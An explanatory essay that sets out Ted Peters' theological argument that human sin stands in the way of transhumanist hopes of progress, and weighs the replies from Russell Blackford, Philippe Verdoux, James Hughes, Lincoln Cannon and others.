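# Responses to Ted Peters' theological critique of transhumanism

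## What does Ted Peters say is wrong with transhumanism?

Ted Peters, an American Lutheran pastor and theologian, has argued since 2008 that transhumanists trust progress naively because they ignore what Christians call sin. Transhumanism, often written H+, is a movement that advocates using technology to extend human capacities and lifespan well beyond their present limits. Secular and religious transhumanists, as well as other theologians, have replied to Peters or to arguments like his, and some complain that he attacks a caricature.

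Peters was familiar with technology before he took up transhumanism. His father was an automotive engineer, and Peters was a futurist in the 1970s; he now jokes that he is a "recovering futurist". His *Curriculum Vitae* (2022) lists a post in theology and ethics in Berkeley, California, that he has held since 1978 and a 1994 book on sin, as well as four years on the ethics advisory board of Geron, a stem cell company.

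*Engaging Transhumanism*, from Metanexus, credits the biologist Julian Huxley with coining the word "transhumanism". Peters examines transhumanist hopes that go beyond better health. Some transhumanists want medicine to stop ageing, which he calls radical life extension. Others want to copy the mind into a computer, which he calls cybernetic immortality. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects a "Singularity" around 2045, when machines more intelligent than people will begin to design their own successors. The posthuman would come after that, a being descended from humans or made by them, with far greater capacities.

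### The argument in steps

Peters published the argument in June 2008 as "Transhumanism and the Posthuman Future: Will Technological Progress Get Us There?" in *The Global Spiral*, the Metanexus Institute's online magazine. He returned to it in 2011 in "Progress and Provolution: Will Transhumanism Leave Sin Behind?", a chapter of *Transhumanism and Transcendence*, edited by the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner. He also presented it in a recorded talk, *The Future of Transhumanism as a New Religious Movement*, almost certainly at a conference in Piedmont, California, on 10 May 2014. In *Religion and Transhumanism Conference 10 May 2014 in Piedmont CA* (2014), the Mormon Transhumanist Association promised to record every presentation there and named its president, Lincoln Cannon, as a speaker. On the recording, Peters takes a question from someone named Lincoln who is due to speak later.

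In order, the argument runs:

1. Transhumanists expect technology to remake the human condition, ending ageing, suffering and even death.
2. That expectation assumes progress: the future will grow out of the present and will be better.
3. To justify their confidence, transhumanists appeal to evolution, which they believe heads toward greater intelligence.
4. Evolution has no such direction, so it guarantees nothing.
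5. People turn good inventions to destructive use, and better technology gives them more to destroy with.
6. Technology therefore cannot bring utopia. Sin stands in the way, and only grace can heal sin.

Peters uses "sin" to mean a lasting condition more than a list of misdeeds. In his view, people are estranged from God, and this shows when they use good things destructively. Grace is God's act of forgiving and transforming them, which they have not earned.

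Peters' conclusion depends mainly on his claim about sin. If evolution has no direction, transhumanists lose one reason for thinking that progress must come. That isn't a reason to think progress won't come, and it doesn't affect transhumanists who never thought progress was guaranteed.

Peters thinks transhumanism concerns theologians because he sees people asking technology for what religion used to promise. On a 2014 panel with Byron Belitsos and Jason Xu, he described it as one of several secular outlooks in which "discarded religious beliefs come back in a disguised, scientized form". He asked whether it was a new religious movement and answered "yes and no". It has a vision of transcendence and a call to self-sacrifice for the sake of more intelligent descendants, but no central guru and hardly any worship. In *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian* (2019), he wrote without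 that qualification that transhumanism is already religious.

### Does evolution aim at intelligence?

Peters relies on Simon Young, who wrote *Designer Evolution* (2006), and on Kurzweil for the transhumanist view of evolution. Young holds that the world is a process of growing complexity and that humans have an innate "will to evolve", and he concludes that they ought to foster it. Peters objects that this moves straight from describing nature to issuing a moral command. Kurzweil goes further and makes what Peters calls "a whopper of an assumption", that the universe itself has a purpose, which is to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge.

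Peters replies that biologists are close to unanimous that evolution does not progress. Darwin wavered on the point, but Peters follows the biologist Francisco Ayala, who holds that reproductive fitness is the only measure of evolutionary success. Humans have many babies because they are intelligent, but beetles and ants have more, and cockroaches will still be breeding when humans are gone. Peters does not deny that technology progresses, but he thinks transhumanists have seen it progress for two or three centuries and wrongly read the same pattern into nature.

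The biology is sound, but it counts less against Kurzweil than Peters supposes. In the 2019 paper, Peters points to the words "inevitable" and "necessarily" in a passage where Kurzweil predicts that machines will reach and then surpass human intelligence, and he comments that the prediction relies on progressive evolution. But the reasons Kurzweil gives in that passage are research on the brain, research on algorithms and the exponential growth of computing power. These are engineering trends, and Ayala's example of cockroaches has no bearing on whether they will continue.

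### The power to destroy

Peters' claim about misuse comes from one of his teachers, Langdon Gilkey, who sat on his doctoral committee at the University of Chicago. Gilkey was a student of the theologians Reinhold Niebuhr and Paul Tillich. Peters describes them as people who had lived through two world wars, with an economic depression in between, and had seen destruction grow in proportion to technology. That experience led to the principle Peters takes from Gilkey, that whatever good a technical advance does for society, it permits "an equal advance in the power to do evil".

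One of Peters' examples is a brain chip that holds the whole *Encyclopædia Britannica* and receives updates from a server. Its owner can recall any fact instantly. But even if the chip works properly, whoever runs the server can also send false facts or commercials that nobody can escape. If the wrong party came to power, it could use the same channel to put thoughts into people's heads.

Peters wrote that the transhumanist vision lacks ambiguity, by which he means an awareness that human nature has two sides. "Progress will not cure us of sin," he wrote. He is as interested in petty damage as in tyranny. Some people spray graffiti on beautiful buildings and others write computer viruses, and he asks whether every new technology will attract a vandal. In the abstract of a 2009 conference paper, *Perils and Promises in the Transhumanist Vision*, he wrote that the human capacity for "graffiti,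 sabotage, domination, war, and destruction" advances along with technology.

Peters does not justify Gilkey's word "equal." He offers no measure for comparing a vaccine with a bomb, and people do not always use the powers they have. His argument needs only the weaker claim that technical advance does not by itself make people less willing to kill, and the two wars do support that.

A member of the 2014 audience raised the possibility that some later technology could change that willingness. On this view, if malice is rooted in brain chemistry, science could in principle correct it along with everything else. Peters compared the idea to Socrates' hope, before his death, that his soul would do pure philosophy once free of the body and its wants, and asked whether Kurzweil had something like that in mind. The questioner was reporting the view more than defending it, and went on to doubt that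 minds inside a computer would behave any better, so Peters never had to give a full answer.

### Futurum and adventus

Peters uses two Latin words to explain why he thinks human effort cannot reach utopia. *Futurum* is the future that grows out of the present through natural causes and human effort. His example is his father designing new hood latches for General Motors cars. Each design builds on earlier ones, and the engineer studies the trends, decides which to pursue and takes control. *Adventus*, "arrival", is the future that comes as a gift from God and that humans cannot produce. His example is the New Jerusalem, the city in the Book of Revelation where God wipes away every tear and there is no more death.

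Peters is willing to call the New Jerusalem a utopia, and he sees nothing wrong with hoping for it. So Christians and transhumanists can want many of the same things and still disagree about who can bring them about.

In 2008 Peters used the distinction more combatively. Russell Blackford, an Australian philosopher who edited the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, reconstructs the argument in *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, his reply in Metanexus. On Blackford's reconstruction, Peters argues that transhumanists are naive because they accept only *futurum*, and anyone who relies on *futurum* needs a doctrine of progress, which is naive.

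Elsewhere Peters draws the line less sharply. In a column for Patheos, *H+ 2* (2022), he writes that *adventus* also acts in the present: at every moment God releases people from the "deterministic grip of past causes", and this is what lets them make anything new. When someone at the 2014 conference contrasted waiting for heaven with building it, he declined to choose, saying that God prompts the vision of a better world and engineers work to close the gap between that vision and the present. On this account, even the hood latch depends partly on *adventus*. Peters reserves the last threshold for God alone. He calls anything technology achieves short of it "penultimate", and he thinks transhumanists deserve thanks for it.

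Peters can be relaxed about whether the technology will work because his deeper objection would hold even if it did. He recalls that Geron's founder hoped to beat death with stem cells, while most of the company's scientists concluded that nobody would live much past 120. By 2019 he was noting that life expectancy in much of the developed world kept rising, and he wondered whether the transhumanists might be realistic after all. In *Christian Transhumanism and Transhumanist Christianity* (2024) he writes that a technological immortality would be an "unredeemed immortality", in which people went on living forever in the same estrangement from God. No laboratory result could count against that claim, but it also gives a reader who does not already believe in sin and redemption no reason to expect the technology to disappoint.

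### Intelligence and love

The 2019 paper also criticizes transhumanists for prizing intelligence above everything and expecting it to redeem people. Peters writes that only love can transform people. He argues that more intelligence could make evil more destructive, while more love increases compassion and peace at any level of intelligence.

Peters calls transhumanism a form of Gnosticism, after ancient religious teachings that promised to redeem the spirit through knowledge. In the Gnostic story, people live in darkness, each with a smothered spark of the divine, until a redeemer comes to enlighten them. In Peters' comparison, human intelligence corresponds to the spark and the Singularity to the redeemer. He says the early Christians answered that people are separated from God by a fault in the will, not by ignorance, because people who have all the knowledge they need can still decide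 to pursue evil. A cleverer mind with the same will only has more opportunities for "perversion, exploitation, and violence".

The comparison holds only if transhumanists believe that intelligence makes people good, and the paper offers little evidence that they do. Peters quotes Kurzweil predicting minds trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided brain, cleaner industry, and the means to overcome hunger and poverty, but he quotes no prediction from Kurzweil that more intelligent beings will be kinder.

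Transhumanists can also prefer love to intelligence. In the 2014 talk, Peters credited this preference to Jim Ledford, a Christian transhumanist he had met at a conference at Arizona State University, who wanted love to take the place that intelligence usually holds in the movement. Peters summed up the view as preferring a stupid lover to an intelligent warmonger. He did not dispute it, and said he wanted to raise a different issue, the belief in progress.

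### What Peters does not oppose

These criticisms are not a case against enhancement, and Peters said so at the start. Blackford quoted the thesis of the 2008 article in a post that July for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). In it, Peters calls transhumanist assumptions about progress naive because they overlook "the human proclivity to turn good into evil". But he also writes that researchers in genetics and nanotechnology "should proceed toward developing new and enhancing technologies", while constantly watching for ways people could use them destructively. Near the end of the article he repeats that "we should move forward", so long as nobody presumes that progress is guaranteed.

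Peters also does not argue, as many religious critics do, that people who seize powers belonging to God or nature will suffer for it, like Prometheus and Frankenstein. In the talk he says he expects the wider culture to keep raising this worry, but he does not share it. By 2024 he was accusing transhumanists of "Promethean hubris", though he meant that they overrate what technology can do. He calls himself a "transhumanist sympathizer" in a short statement, *Ted Peters* (2020). He told the 2014 conference that he hoped transhumanists would "give it their best shot", since the medical by-products might benefit everyone even if utopia never came.

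His tone varies more than his position. In the 2019 paper, Peters writes of techno-priests and a new Tower of Babel, warns about wolves in sheep's clothing, and declares that belonging to *Homo sapiens* is "plenty good enough". Taken literally, that leaves little reason to enhance anybody. Yet he closes the same paper by applauding the transhumanists' vision of a healed future. In 2024, while arguing for what he calls a Transhumanist Christianity, Peters largely endorsed the "moderate" transhumanism of the philosopher Benedikt Paul Göcke. Göcke would increase the capacities humans already have and protect their moral freedom, but would not replace them with posthumans. Peters' one complaint was that Göcke, too, pays insufficient attention to the moral ambiguity in human nature.

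## Did Peters misrepresent transhumanists?

Peters' 2008 article came out of a project that included no transhumanists. Arizona State University received a grant from the Metanexus Institute in 2006 to examine transhumanism. The university held two lecture series and then, in April 2008, a workshop where Peters and four other scholars spoke. *The Global Spiral* published their papers in June, with an introduction by the guest editor, the historian Hava Tirosh-Samuelson. Most of the six pieces were hostile to transhumanism. Blackford (2009), in *How to avoid a spiral of nonsense; or, the transhumanists strike back*, complained that the organizers had spent large sums without bringing one self-described transhumanist to Arizona.

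Natasha Vita-More, who had been writing about the transhuman since the 1980s, contacted the editors, and they agreed to a second issue in which transhumanists could answer. It came out in February 2009 with ten authors. In her *Introduction to "H+: Transhumanism Answers Its Critics"*, she pointed out that many of the movement's pioneers were still alive and wondered why the critics had not emailed or telephoned them.

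She asked Blackford, an outspoken atheist with mixed feelings about calling himself a transhumanist, to respond to Peters. He had already reviewed all six pieces on his blog, and in *Transhumanist theology* (2008) he judged Peters' the best.

### A composite opponent

Blackford's main charge is that Peters combined propositions from Kurzweil and Young into one system and criticized the result as transhumanism. In his Metanexus reply, Blackford calls that system "Peters' own synthesis". He describes Kurzweil as a fellow traveller who does not even call himself a transhumanist, and he says Young's book is not generally accepted in the movement. In *On "Engaging Transhumanism"* (2008), a blog post about Tirosh-Samuelson's introduction, he had written that Young's book was unpopular among most transhumanists he knew, and one commenter said they had never heard of it.

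Blackford thinks transhumanism is so varied that its supporters share only one simple idea, which is that it is desirable, within limits that still need working out, to use new technology to enhance people's physical and mental capacities and improve other human traits. Some who accept this want little more than faster approval for therapeutic cloning. Others imagine turning whole galaxies into a medium for blissful consciousness, and some are religious. In Blackford's view, a critic may attack the shared idea or particular transhumanist positions, but should not treat a refutation of a mixture of two writers' opinions as a refutation of transhumanism.

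Peters accepts the essential idea, which is a problem for this defence. He wants researchers to keep developing enhancement technologies, and Blackford therefore tells him to embrace transhumanism and declare himself an ally. If the definition makes a critic of the movement count as a member, it is probably incomplete. Max More, who says he coined the modern sense of the word, gives a fuller definition in *H+: True Transhumanism*, his contribution to the same issue. According to More, transhumanists seek "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form. He is answering the philosopher Don Ihde, not Peters, and he too complains of a straw man. But he also writes that humans have the opportunity to "advance nature's evolution to new peaks", which is close to the language Peters found in Young.

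Peters's reading of Young is better supported than Blackford's. Blackford agrees with Peters that evolution has no built-in direction and that nobody can derive a moral command directly from it. He says that transhumanists who think otherwise are open to criticism, but adds in an endnote that he cannot see that Young made any such error. That is hard to reconcile with Young's own words. Tirosh-Samuelson's Metanexus introduction quotes Young, with page numbers, calling human consciousness an "inevitable product of the evolutionary process", and Peters quotes him telling readers to act "in harmony with the essential nature of the evolutionary process". Blackford had also acknowledged in June 2008 that the view of evolution as purposeful "may well be Young's".

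Peters quoted Young fairly, but he never shows that Young represents other transhumanists. Blackford's evidence that Young does not is mostly his own acquaintance with the movement, which is not much stronger. Statements by transhumanist organizations are more reliable evidence, and Peters read from one in his 2014 talk. In it, the World Transhumanist Association declared that technology will "radically" change humanity, and that it foresaw "the feasibility of redesigning the human condition". The association was predicting that people will change and could direct the change. It did not claim that evolution guarantees an improvement, and Peters had to rely on Young for that claim.

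### Six trite truths

Blackford also doubts that the movement needed Peters' warning. He lists six "trite truths", which he cannot imagine anyone denying:

1. Technological advances involve compromises and trade-offs.
2. They happen in unexpected ways and find unexpected uses.
3. Implants have disadvantages as well as advantages, and they wear out.
4. Predictions about future technologies are unreliable.
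5. People will sometimes use new technologies out of spite or malice, and will typically use them in their own interest.
6. Science fiction is one resource, among others, for thinking about the future.

He took the first four from Ihde's paper and the last from one by the literary critic Katherine Hayles. He concedes the point about malice to Peters. He suggests that if transhumanists leave such things out of their manifestos, it is most likely because they are too obvious to state.

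Transhumanists may leave human malice out of their manifestos because they think the danger is too obvious to mention, but they would also leave it out if they had never thought of it. People can also agree with a truism and then forget it when they make forecasts. Peters' complaint was about how much weight transhumanists give to human malice, and he could grant that all of them would acknowledge it.

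### Different or better?

Peters argued that transhumanists are bound to be naive on this point because they rely on *futurum*, the future that grows out of the present, and *futurum* requires a doctrine of progress. Blackford sets out this argument in order to rebut it.

Blackford accepts that most transhumanists expect the future to come about without divine intervention, but he denies that this commits them to a doctrine of progress. Drawing on the literary critic Robert Scholes, he says that before the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries people probably could not imagine future societies organized very differently from their own. It became apparent only in the nineteenth century that technology was changing society permanently. People now expect a very different future because such changes have been going on for three or four centuries, but they need not expect a better one. Someone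 can consistently believe that the future will come from natural causes and still fear that it will be dreadful.

He is right, and Peters' own examples show that the argument only works if "progress" changes its meaning partway through. Peters told the 2014 conference that *futurum* is "the future of progress", and illustrated it with his father's hood latches. In his Patheos column he wrote that "technological progress is futurum at work". Progress of this kind means that each design builds on the last. Peters believes in it himself, and nobody thinks him naive for it. He calls it naive to believe that things in general get better, but *futurum* does not require that belief.

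Peters could still make the weaker claim that people who campaign for enhancement must at least expect it to do more good than harm. Most of them surely do, but they could have allowed for misuse in reaching that view. Peters seems to share it, since he tells the researchers to carry on.

### Will religion stand in the way?

The two men also disagreed about whether transhumanists should fear religious opposition. Peters called it a mistake to expect religion to obstruct them. He pointed out that God announces "a new thing" in Isaiah and makes all things new in Revelation. Christian hospitals are full of advanced technology. Peters wrote that if a theologian did criticize transhumanists, it would be for thinking that technology could achieve a transformation that only God can bring about, not out of attachment to the past.

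Blackford found this "rather disingenuous". He did not dispute that Peters' own theology welcomes change, and was willing to suppose that it was correct. But transhumanists who worry about bans need to know which religious views have political influence, and they cannot learn that from verses about newness. Peters had offered no survey of what theologians think. In reply, Blackford cited the historical opposition to anaesthesia and the contraceptive pill. He gave no source for anaesthesia, but for contraception he cited *Humanae Vitae*, the 1968 encyclical, and noted that the Catholic Church still regards the pill and the condom as sins against the natural order. The pill is also a closer parallel to enhancement than anything done in the hospitals Peters cites, because it changes how a healthy body works.

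Peters' later work supports Blackford here. His 2024 article cites Wesley J. Smith, a Christian writer who holds that nobody can be both a Christian and a transhumanist. It also cites "A Roman Catholic View: Technological Progress? Yes. Transhumanism? No.", a chapter by Brian Patrick Green, with whom Peters has edited a book. Neither amounts to a ban, and the article also includes Christians who favour enhancement. But Blackford claimed only that enough Christians might be opposed to make the fear reasonable.

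### What transhumanists believed about progress

Blackford cites a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and co-founder of the World Transhumanist Association, as evidence that transhumanists think about danger. The paper, published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, is about existential risks, meaning outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life from Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Bostrom concluded that the greatest of these risks now come from technology. In *Transhumanism, Progress and the Future*, Verdoux (2009) counts 23 categories of risk in Bostrom's list, including engineered germs that could kill everyone and the misuse of nanotechnology. He also reports Bostrom's view that humanity has at least a 25 per cent chance of destroying itself within a century.

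Bostrom published all this six years before Peters accused transhumanists of overlooking the human habit of turning good into evil. The Transhumanist Declaration of 1998 had also said it would be tragic if intelligent life died out through "some disaster or war involving advanced technologies". By 2009, Max More thought the movement's emphasis on risk had gone too far.

Philippe Verdoux, however, used Bostrom's risks to criticize his fellow transhumanists. He wrote that most of them accepted progress as a "central dogma", and he urged them to drop the notion of absolute progress, the view that history is a record of improvement in human life. He gave three reasons. Technology keeps adding ways humanity could end. People who describe history as progress count the problems technology has solved and leave out the ones it created. And according to anthropological evidence, hunter-gatherers were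 remarkably healthy and had far more leisure than most people have today.

His best example is Kurzweil's proposal for an army of police nanobots to stop other nanobots from replicating out of control and consuming everything. Even if it worked, people would be only about as safe as they are now, when nobody has built either kind, and they would have an expensive defence system to maintain. Calling this progress overlooks the fact that the danger came from building nanobots.

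In *Problems of Transhumanism*, James Hughes (2010), who sat on the board of the transhumanist organization Humanity+, described transhumanists as "torn between their Enlightenment faith in inevitable progress" and their awareness that humanity may not have a future. They had been exuberant in the 1990s but increasingly tempered their expectations after the dot-com crash of 2000. Hughes thought that many still believed progress was inevitable. He put Kurzweil firmly in this group but not More, because More treated "perpetual progress" as a goal and had said in 2002 that he distrusted all arguments to inevitability.

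Hughes also records that in 2009, at Bostrom's urging, the board rewrote the Declaration to include the sentence "Although all progress is change, not all change is progress." This is almost exactly Blackford's answer to the *futurum* argument. But the board added it the year after Peters' article, which suggests that some transhumanists still needed the reminder.

Neither Verdoux nor Hughes was writing about Peters, and neither counted how many transhumanists held the belief, so "most" and "many" are impressions. But both men knew the movement from inside and wished it well, and their impressions support Peters on the point that matters most to him, that the belief he attacked was common. Both also treat Kurzweil as a leading example of the belief, whatever he prefers to call himself, which makes it harder to dismiss him as an outsider.

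Verdoux supports Blackford in another respect. He rejects the idea of progress but still argues for enhancement as the safest course open to humanity, even though he thinks it makes self-destruction more likely. So a transhumanist can give up the belief in progress and keep the essential idea. But Verdoux's example also shows that Blackford was wrong to infer, in his 2008 post, that because Peters' position could be advanced within the movement, "it can't be a critique of the transhumanist movement". Verdoux advanced a very similar position within the movement, and it was plainly a critique.

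Peters' mistake was to write about transhumanists in general. If he had said that many of them were naive about progress, Verdoux and Hughes would have supported the claim, and Blackford would have had little to object to, since he had already conceded that the charge "may well be true of some transhumanists".

### Peters after the exchange

Peters appears not to have published a reply to Blackford, whom he names in neither the 2014 talk nor the 2024 article. He continued to rely on Young. In the talk he presented Young's "totalized" system of metaphysics, psychology and ethics as what transhumanists believe. He also cited the economist Ted Chu, whose book he called the best defence of the transhumanist vision. Like Young, Chu bases ethics on evolutionary history, and he makes "the further evolution of the cosmic creation" humanity's highest goal. Citing both is better evidence than citing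 Young alone, but it adds only one more author's system. In 2024 Peters wrote that transhumanists go to "evolution" for their anthropology, and he again quoted Young. His reference list includes the Transhumanist Declaration.

Peters' tone softened in places. In the 2008 thesis, he called transhumanist assumptions about progress naive. *Between Bioconservatism and transhumanism* (Bardziński, 2015) reports that he declared himself sympathetic to transhumanism in his 2011 chapter "Progress and Provolution". In a 2020 statement, he calls himself a "transhumanist sympathizer", says only that transhumanists "risk becoming unrealistic", and would welcome "a realistic transhumanist zeal". That statement is close to what Blackford had asked of him, which was to be a friend to the movement, and "a friendly critic" where he had to criticize particular people or ideas.

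He also got to know transhumanists, which partly answers Vita-More's complaint. *Religious Transhumanism and Its Critics*, which he edited with Green and Arvin Gouw in 2022, has chapters by Hughes and by Michael LaTorra, one of the ten authors in the reply issue. There is no evidence that Blackford's criticism caused any of this. Peters already favoured developing the technologies in 2008, before Blackford wrote about him, and years of conversation with transhumanists around San Francisco could explain his warmer tone.

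Peters continued to generalize about transhumanists. In *Technological Salvation?*, a newsletter post written some years after the book, he looks back on more than a decade of work with "our transhumanist friends" and gives their thesis as "powerful AI will bring us utopia". In the 2009 issue, More had written that most transhumanists do not even see utopia as a goal.

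## Does human sinfulness defeat the transhumanist hope?

The graffiti and computer viruses that Peters mentioned in his 2014 talk are small crimes, but he thinks they show that some people destroy things for the sake of destroying them. He had already cited viruses as an example in the 2008 article, writing that people create them "with one sole purpose, namely, to destroy", and blaming "something at work in the human mind".

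According to Peters, Kurzweil's answer to viruses was that the good people will just have to be smarter than the virus makers and stay ahead of them. Peters took this as an admission that human nature will not change and that the battle will go on indefinitely. It is an admission, but such a battle can continue without being lost. Computers have become far more useful over the decades, even though people have kept making viruses for them. A transhumanist who expects to need defences forever gives up the hope of perfection but little else.

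### Blackford on human nature

Blackford was not convinced by the virus example. He granted in his Metanexus reply that some people take glee in the havoc they cause, but he thought Peters had overlooked everyone else. Most computer users never write a virus and regard those who do as anti-social pests. People who do far worse things are also a small minority. If Peters meant that humans are always or typically malicious, Blackford wrote, "he is just wrong", and blind to "the strong human propensities for sympathy, cooperation, and compromise".

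Blackford bases this on evolutionary psychology. Humans evolved as social primates who favour themselves, their families and their allies, but who also respond to the suffering of others, even of animals. A workable morality for such creatures will let them pursue their own interests, and even compete for scarce resources or mates, as long as they observe what he calls deontic constraints, or rules about what people must not do to one another. So when Peters warns that individuals and corporations will use new technologies for their own benefit, Blackford agrees that they will but denies that this is a sin in itself. He asks whether societies can set fair limits and whether most people will keep to them most of the time. He sees no reason for pessimism, because if people were that sinful, "human society would be impossible".

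This argument is good, but Peters probably never made the claim it opposes. He wrote in his 2011 chapter, in a sentence Bardziński quotes, that humans "never lose our capacity to tarnish what is shiny", but people can have a capacity all their lives without using it. In the talk he predicted only that there would always be "some human being somewhere" who spoils things. Still, Peters invited the misreading by treating what a few vandals do as evidence about "the human mind".

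### Do vandals only want to destroy?

An audience member at the talk objected to the examples themselves, saying that viruses often have some value to the people who write them. A virus can add someone's computer to a botnet, a network of machines that criminals control remotely, or steal personal details for identity fraud. The audience member also said that people who paint graffiti do not think it wrong and that many who see it appreciate it as art, and mentioned Banksy, the anonymous British street artist. Peters replied only to a separate remark about heaven.

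The objection about viruses undermines Peters' phrase "one sole purpose", but it makes his warning more serious, because theft, unlike vandalism, is profitable. It also exposes a gap in Blackford's reassurance, which contrasts a malicious few with a self-interested majority who mostly behave acceptably. An identity thief is self-interested and may bear the victims no ill will. Blackford would rightly say that the thief has broken the rules, but the example still shows that serious harm does not require malice.

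Peters has a partial answer about graffiti. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 5* (2023), he describes Adam and Eve as stuck in disobedience "combined with self-justification". On that view, vandals who approve of their own work may only be justifying themselves, so their approval proves nothing. But passers-by who admire a mural have nothing to justify, and if they are glad it is there, it is hard to call the mural destruction.

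### Could science cure malice?

Another listener, Buzz, raised the harder objection that malice comes from desires, which come from brain chemistry that science could in principle correct. Peters answered with his comparison to Socrates, who hoped to do pure philosophy once he was free of his body. In Peters' telling, Socrates blamed violence on money and said people want money because they have bodies, so after death nothing would tempt him to do evil.

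The comparison with Socrates does not answer the objection. Socrates hoped to escape his desires by leaving his body, whereas Buzz was talking about repairing desires, which doctors might do in a living brain without uploading anyone. The comparison does count against people who, unlike Buzz, expect uploading to make them good.

Peters could have given better answers from his own work. He warned in the same talk that whoever controls a network of brain chips could put thoughts into people's heads. Anyone who could remove malicious desires would have a similar power, since they would decide which desires counted as malicious. Peters also largely endorses Göcke's moderate transhumanism, which forbids enhancements that conflict with people's character as "free and autonomous moral agents". A compulsory cure for malice would probably break that rule, and although a voluntary one might not, the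 people who most needed it would be unlikely to ask for it.

These answers suggest that a cure would be dangerous or incomplete, not that it is impossible. In 2019 Peters did write that no amount of artificial intelligence or intelligence amplification "can transform the human will", but this claim about intelligence does not address Buzz's question about desire.

### Three claims about sin

Part of the difficulty is that "sin" can stand for at least three different claims:

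- People are typically malicious.
- Some people will always misuse new power.
- Humans are estranged from God in a way that no technology can mend.

Blackford rejects the claim that people are typically malicious, and Peters can drop it without weakening his argument. Blackford accepts that some people will misuse new power and counts this among his trite truths, though he says only that "maybe" there will always be such people. He does not try to refute the claim about estrangement, but he says that he doesn't find the concepts of sinfulness and grace helpful and that the warning against overconfidence can stand "without any theological scaffolding".

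Which of these Peters needs depends on his conclusion. He tells researchers to watch for misuse, and in his 2020 statement he warns that sin "may steer technology toward wanton destruction" before any utopia arrives. Both require only that some people misuse power. Even one incurable vandal would spoil a perfect world, so his stronger conclusion, that technology will never bring utopia, depends on the word "always", which Buzz's objection puts in doubt.

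Peters also concludes that only grace can heal people, which depends on his claim that they are estranged from God. In Patheos' *Religious Transhumanism 9*, he writes that transformation has to do with "your and my relationship with God". This is why he thinks no enhancement could be enough. A drug might stop someone from wanting to hurt others and still leave them estranged from God. In 2019 he said that theologians had learned about this estrangement "from Scripture and history". History can show that people do terrible things, but an atheist can accept all of that evidence and explain it without God. The claim about God rests on Scripture, so it will persuade only readers who already trust it.

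### How much harm can a few people do?

Blackford is right that malicious people are a minority, but the harm they can do also depends on their tools. Suppose, to use a made-up figure for illustration, that one person in a million is malicious, or 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If each of them can injure one person, there are 8,000 victims. If a new technology lets the same 8,000 people injure a thousand each, there are eight million victims. If they can injure a million each, there are eight billion, which is everyone alive.

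If the authorities stop 99 of every 100 attackers, only 80 of the 8,000 succeed. But if each attacker then becomes a thousand times more powerful, the authorities must stop all but one in 100,000 to keep the harm from growing. When Kurzweil says that the good people must stay ahead of the virus makers, he is betting that defences can keep improving as fast as attackers gain power. Defenders can usually learn from failing to stop a computer virus, but they might not survive failing to stop an engineered germ.

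So misuse can be a serious problem even if almost everyone is decent. This argument is secular, and Peters knows that secular people make it. In the talk he cited Bill Joy of Sun Microsystems, who feared escaped germs and self-replicating nanobots and thought humanity was close to "the further perfection of extreme evil". Peters said this was "not a religious position". The argument leaves out whatever good the other 7,999,992,000 people do with the same technology, so it cannot show that the harm will outweigh the benefit.

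The historical record does not clearly support Gilkey's principle about the power to do evil. In *Response to Cris Putnam on Christian Transhumanism*, Cannon (2011) answered a critic who cited 262 million deaths in the twentieth century as evidence that secular humanism had failed. Cannon called the number far too high but said it was lower, relative to population, than in previous centuries, and he referred readers to the psychologist Steven Pinker. If he is right, people killed a smaller share of the population even as they gained far more power to kill, which counts against the idea that destruction must keep pace with technology. This is less reassuring about weapons that could kill most of humanity, because people would need to use them only once.

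### Lincoln Cannon's view of sin

Putnam, whose views Cannon associated with conservative Baptists, had also accused Christian transhumanists of holding a Pelagian view of sin. Pelagianism, named after the early fifth-century Christian teacher Pelagius, is the belief that people can become good by their own effort and do not inherit a sinfulness that only grace can heal. Most churches treat it as a heresy. The theologian Brent Waters, writing in the same 2011 volume as Peters, also compared transhumanism to Pelagianism.

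Cannon agreed that Christian transhumanists tend toward a Pelagian view of sin, but he argued that this view is compatible with Christianity. He gave no evidence for the tendency, and he may have been thinking mainly of Mormons, since he described the Mormon Transhumanist Association as by far the largest group of transhumanists who identify as Christians. He also admitted to hubris, if hubris means aspiring to become like God. "We sin, yet we would repent," he wrote, and he thought refusing to change was worse hubris.

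Cannon and Peters agree that people sin but disagree about how much people can do about it, although Cannon was not answering Peters here. Cannon expects that sinners can reform, and he leaves room for God's grace in the process, including grace that works through technology. Peters locates the fault in the will itself, so he does not think people can repair it by trying harder.

In *What Is Mormon Transhumanism?*, published in a journal that Peters co-edits, Cannon (2015) called evil "an unavoidable risk inherent in any opportunity to create more genuine creators". In the Mormon story, God's children considered two plans at a council in heaven before the creation of this world. One plan would minimize suffering, and nobody would really lose or gain anything. The other would maximize people's growth, at the risk of producing "new angels and demons, new gods and devils". God chose the second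 plan.

Peters later interviewed Cannon for Patheos, where Cannon added that Christ had championed the riskier plan and Satan the safer one. Cannon also explained that God could not simply have created good people without the risk. In Mormon belief, God organized the universe from eternal matter, under eternal laws, rather than making it from nothing. Cannon thinks logic also limits God, because a world without any possibility of evil could not contain good. In his view, people acquire divine qualities partly by doing good, so they need a world where they could do otherwise.

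Cannon's account gives religious transhumanists a reason, independent of inherited sin, to distrust a cure for malice. If scientists altered everyone's brain so that nobody could choose evil, they would bring the world closer to the plan God rejected. Cannon does not draw this conclusion, and he might welcome a treatment that left people free to choose.

His account offers a reason why God would permit evil, but it does not reduce the danger, which grows as the creators become more powerful. Cannon recognizes this, writing that tools can help tyrants oppress people and could cause catastrophes worse than nuclear war, and he calls for "exquisite caution". That brings him close to Peters, who ended the interview by saying that he applauded every technological leap forward but feared that each could be a blessing or a curse. Peters added that only divine grace could deliver people from that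 ambiguity.

### Endless life without grace

Peters restated his position in 2024, writing that radical life extension and cybernetic immortality "only extend original sin indefinitely". By original sin he means the sinfulness that all humans share. He objects to this "unredeemed immortality" and contrasts it with the Christian hope that God will raise the dead to eternal life with him. Peters quotes the Christian writer Carmen Fowler LaBerge, who allows that a longer life may have much good in it but warns that "sin is prone to ruin good things".

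LaBerge's warning is about how people behave, and an atheist could share it. Peters' own point is a reason not to call endless life salvation, but not a reason to refuse a longer life. A surgeon who saves a forty-year-old also prolongs a life that Peters would call fallen, and Peters does not object to surgery. Transhumanists who want more healthy years, not reconciliation with God, would still get what they wanted. Cannon does want people to become like God, so Peters' point challenges him more seriously. He could reply, in keeping with what he wrote to Putnam, that people who live longer also have more time to repent.

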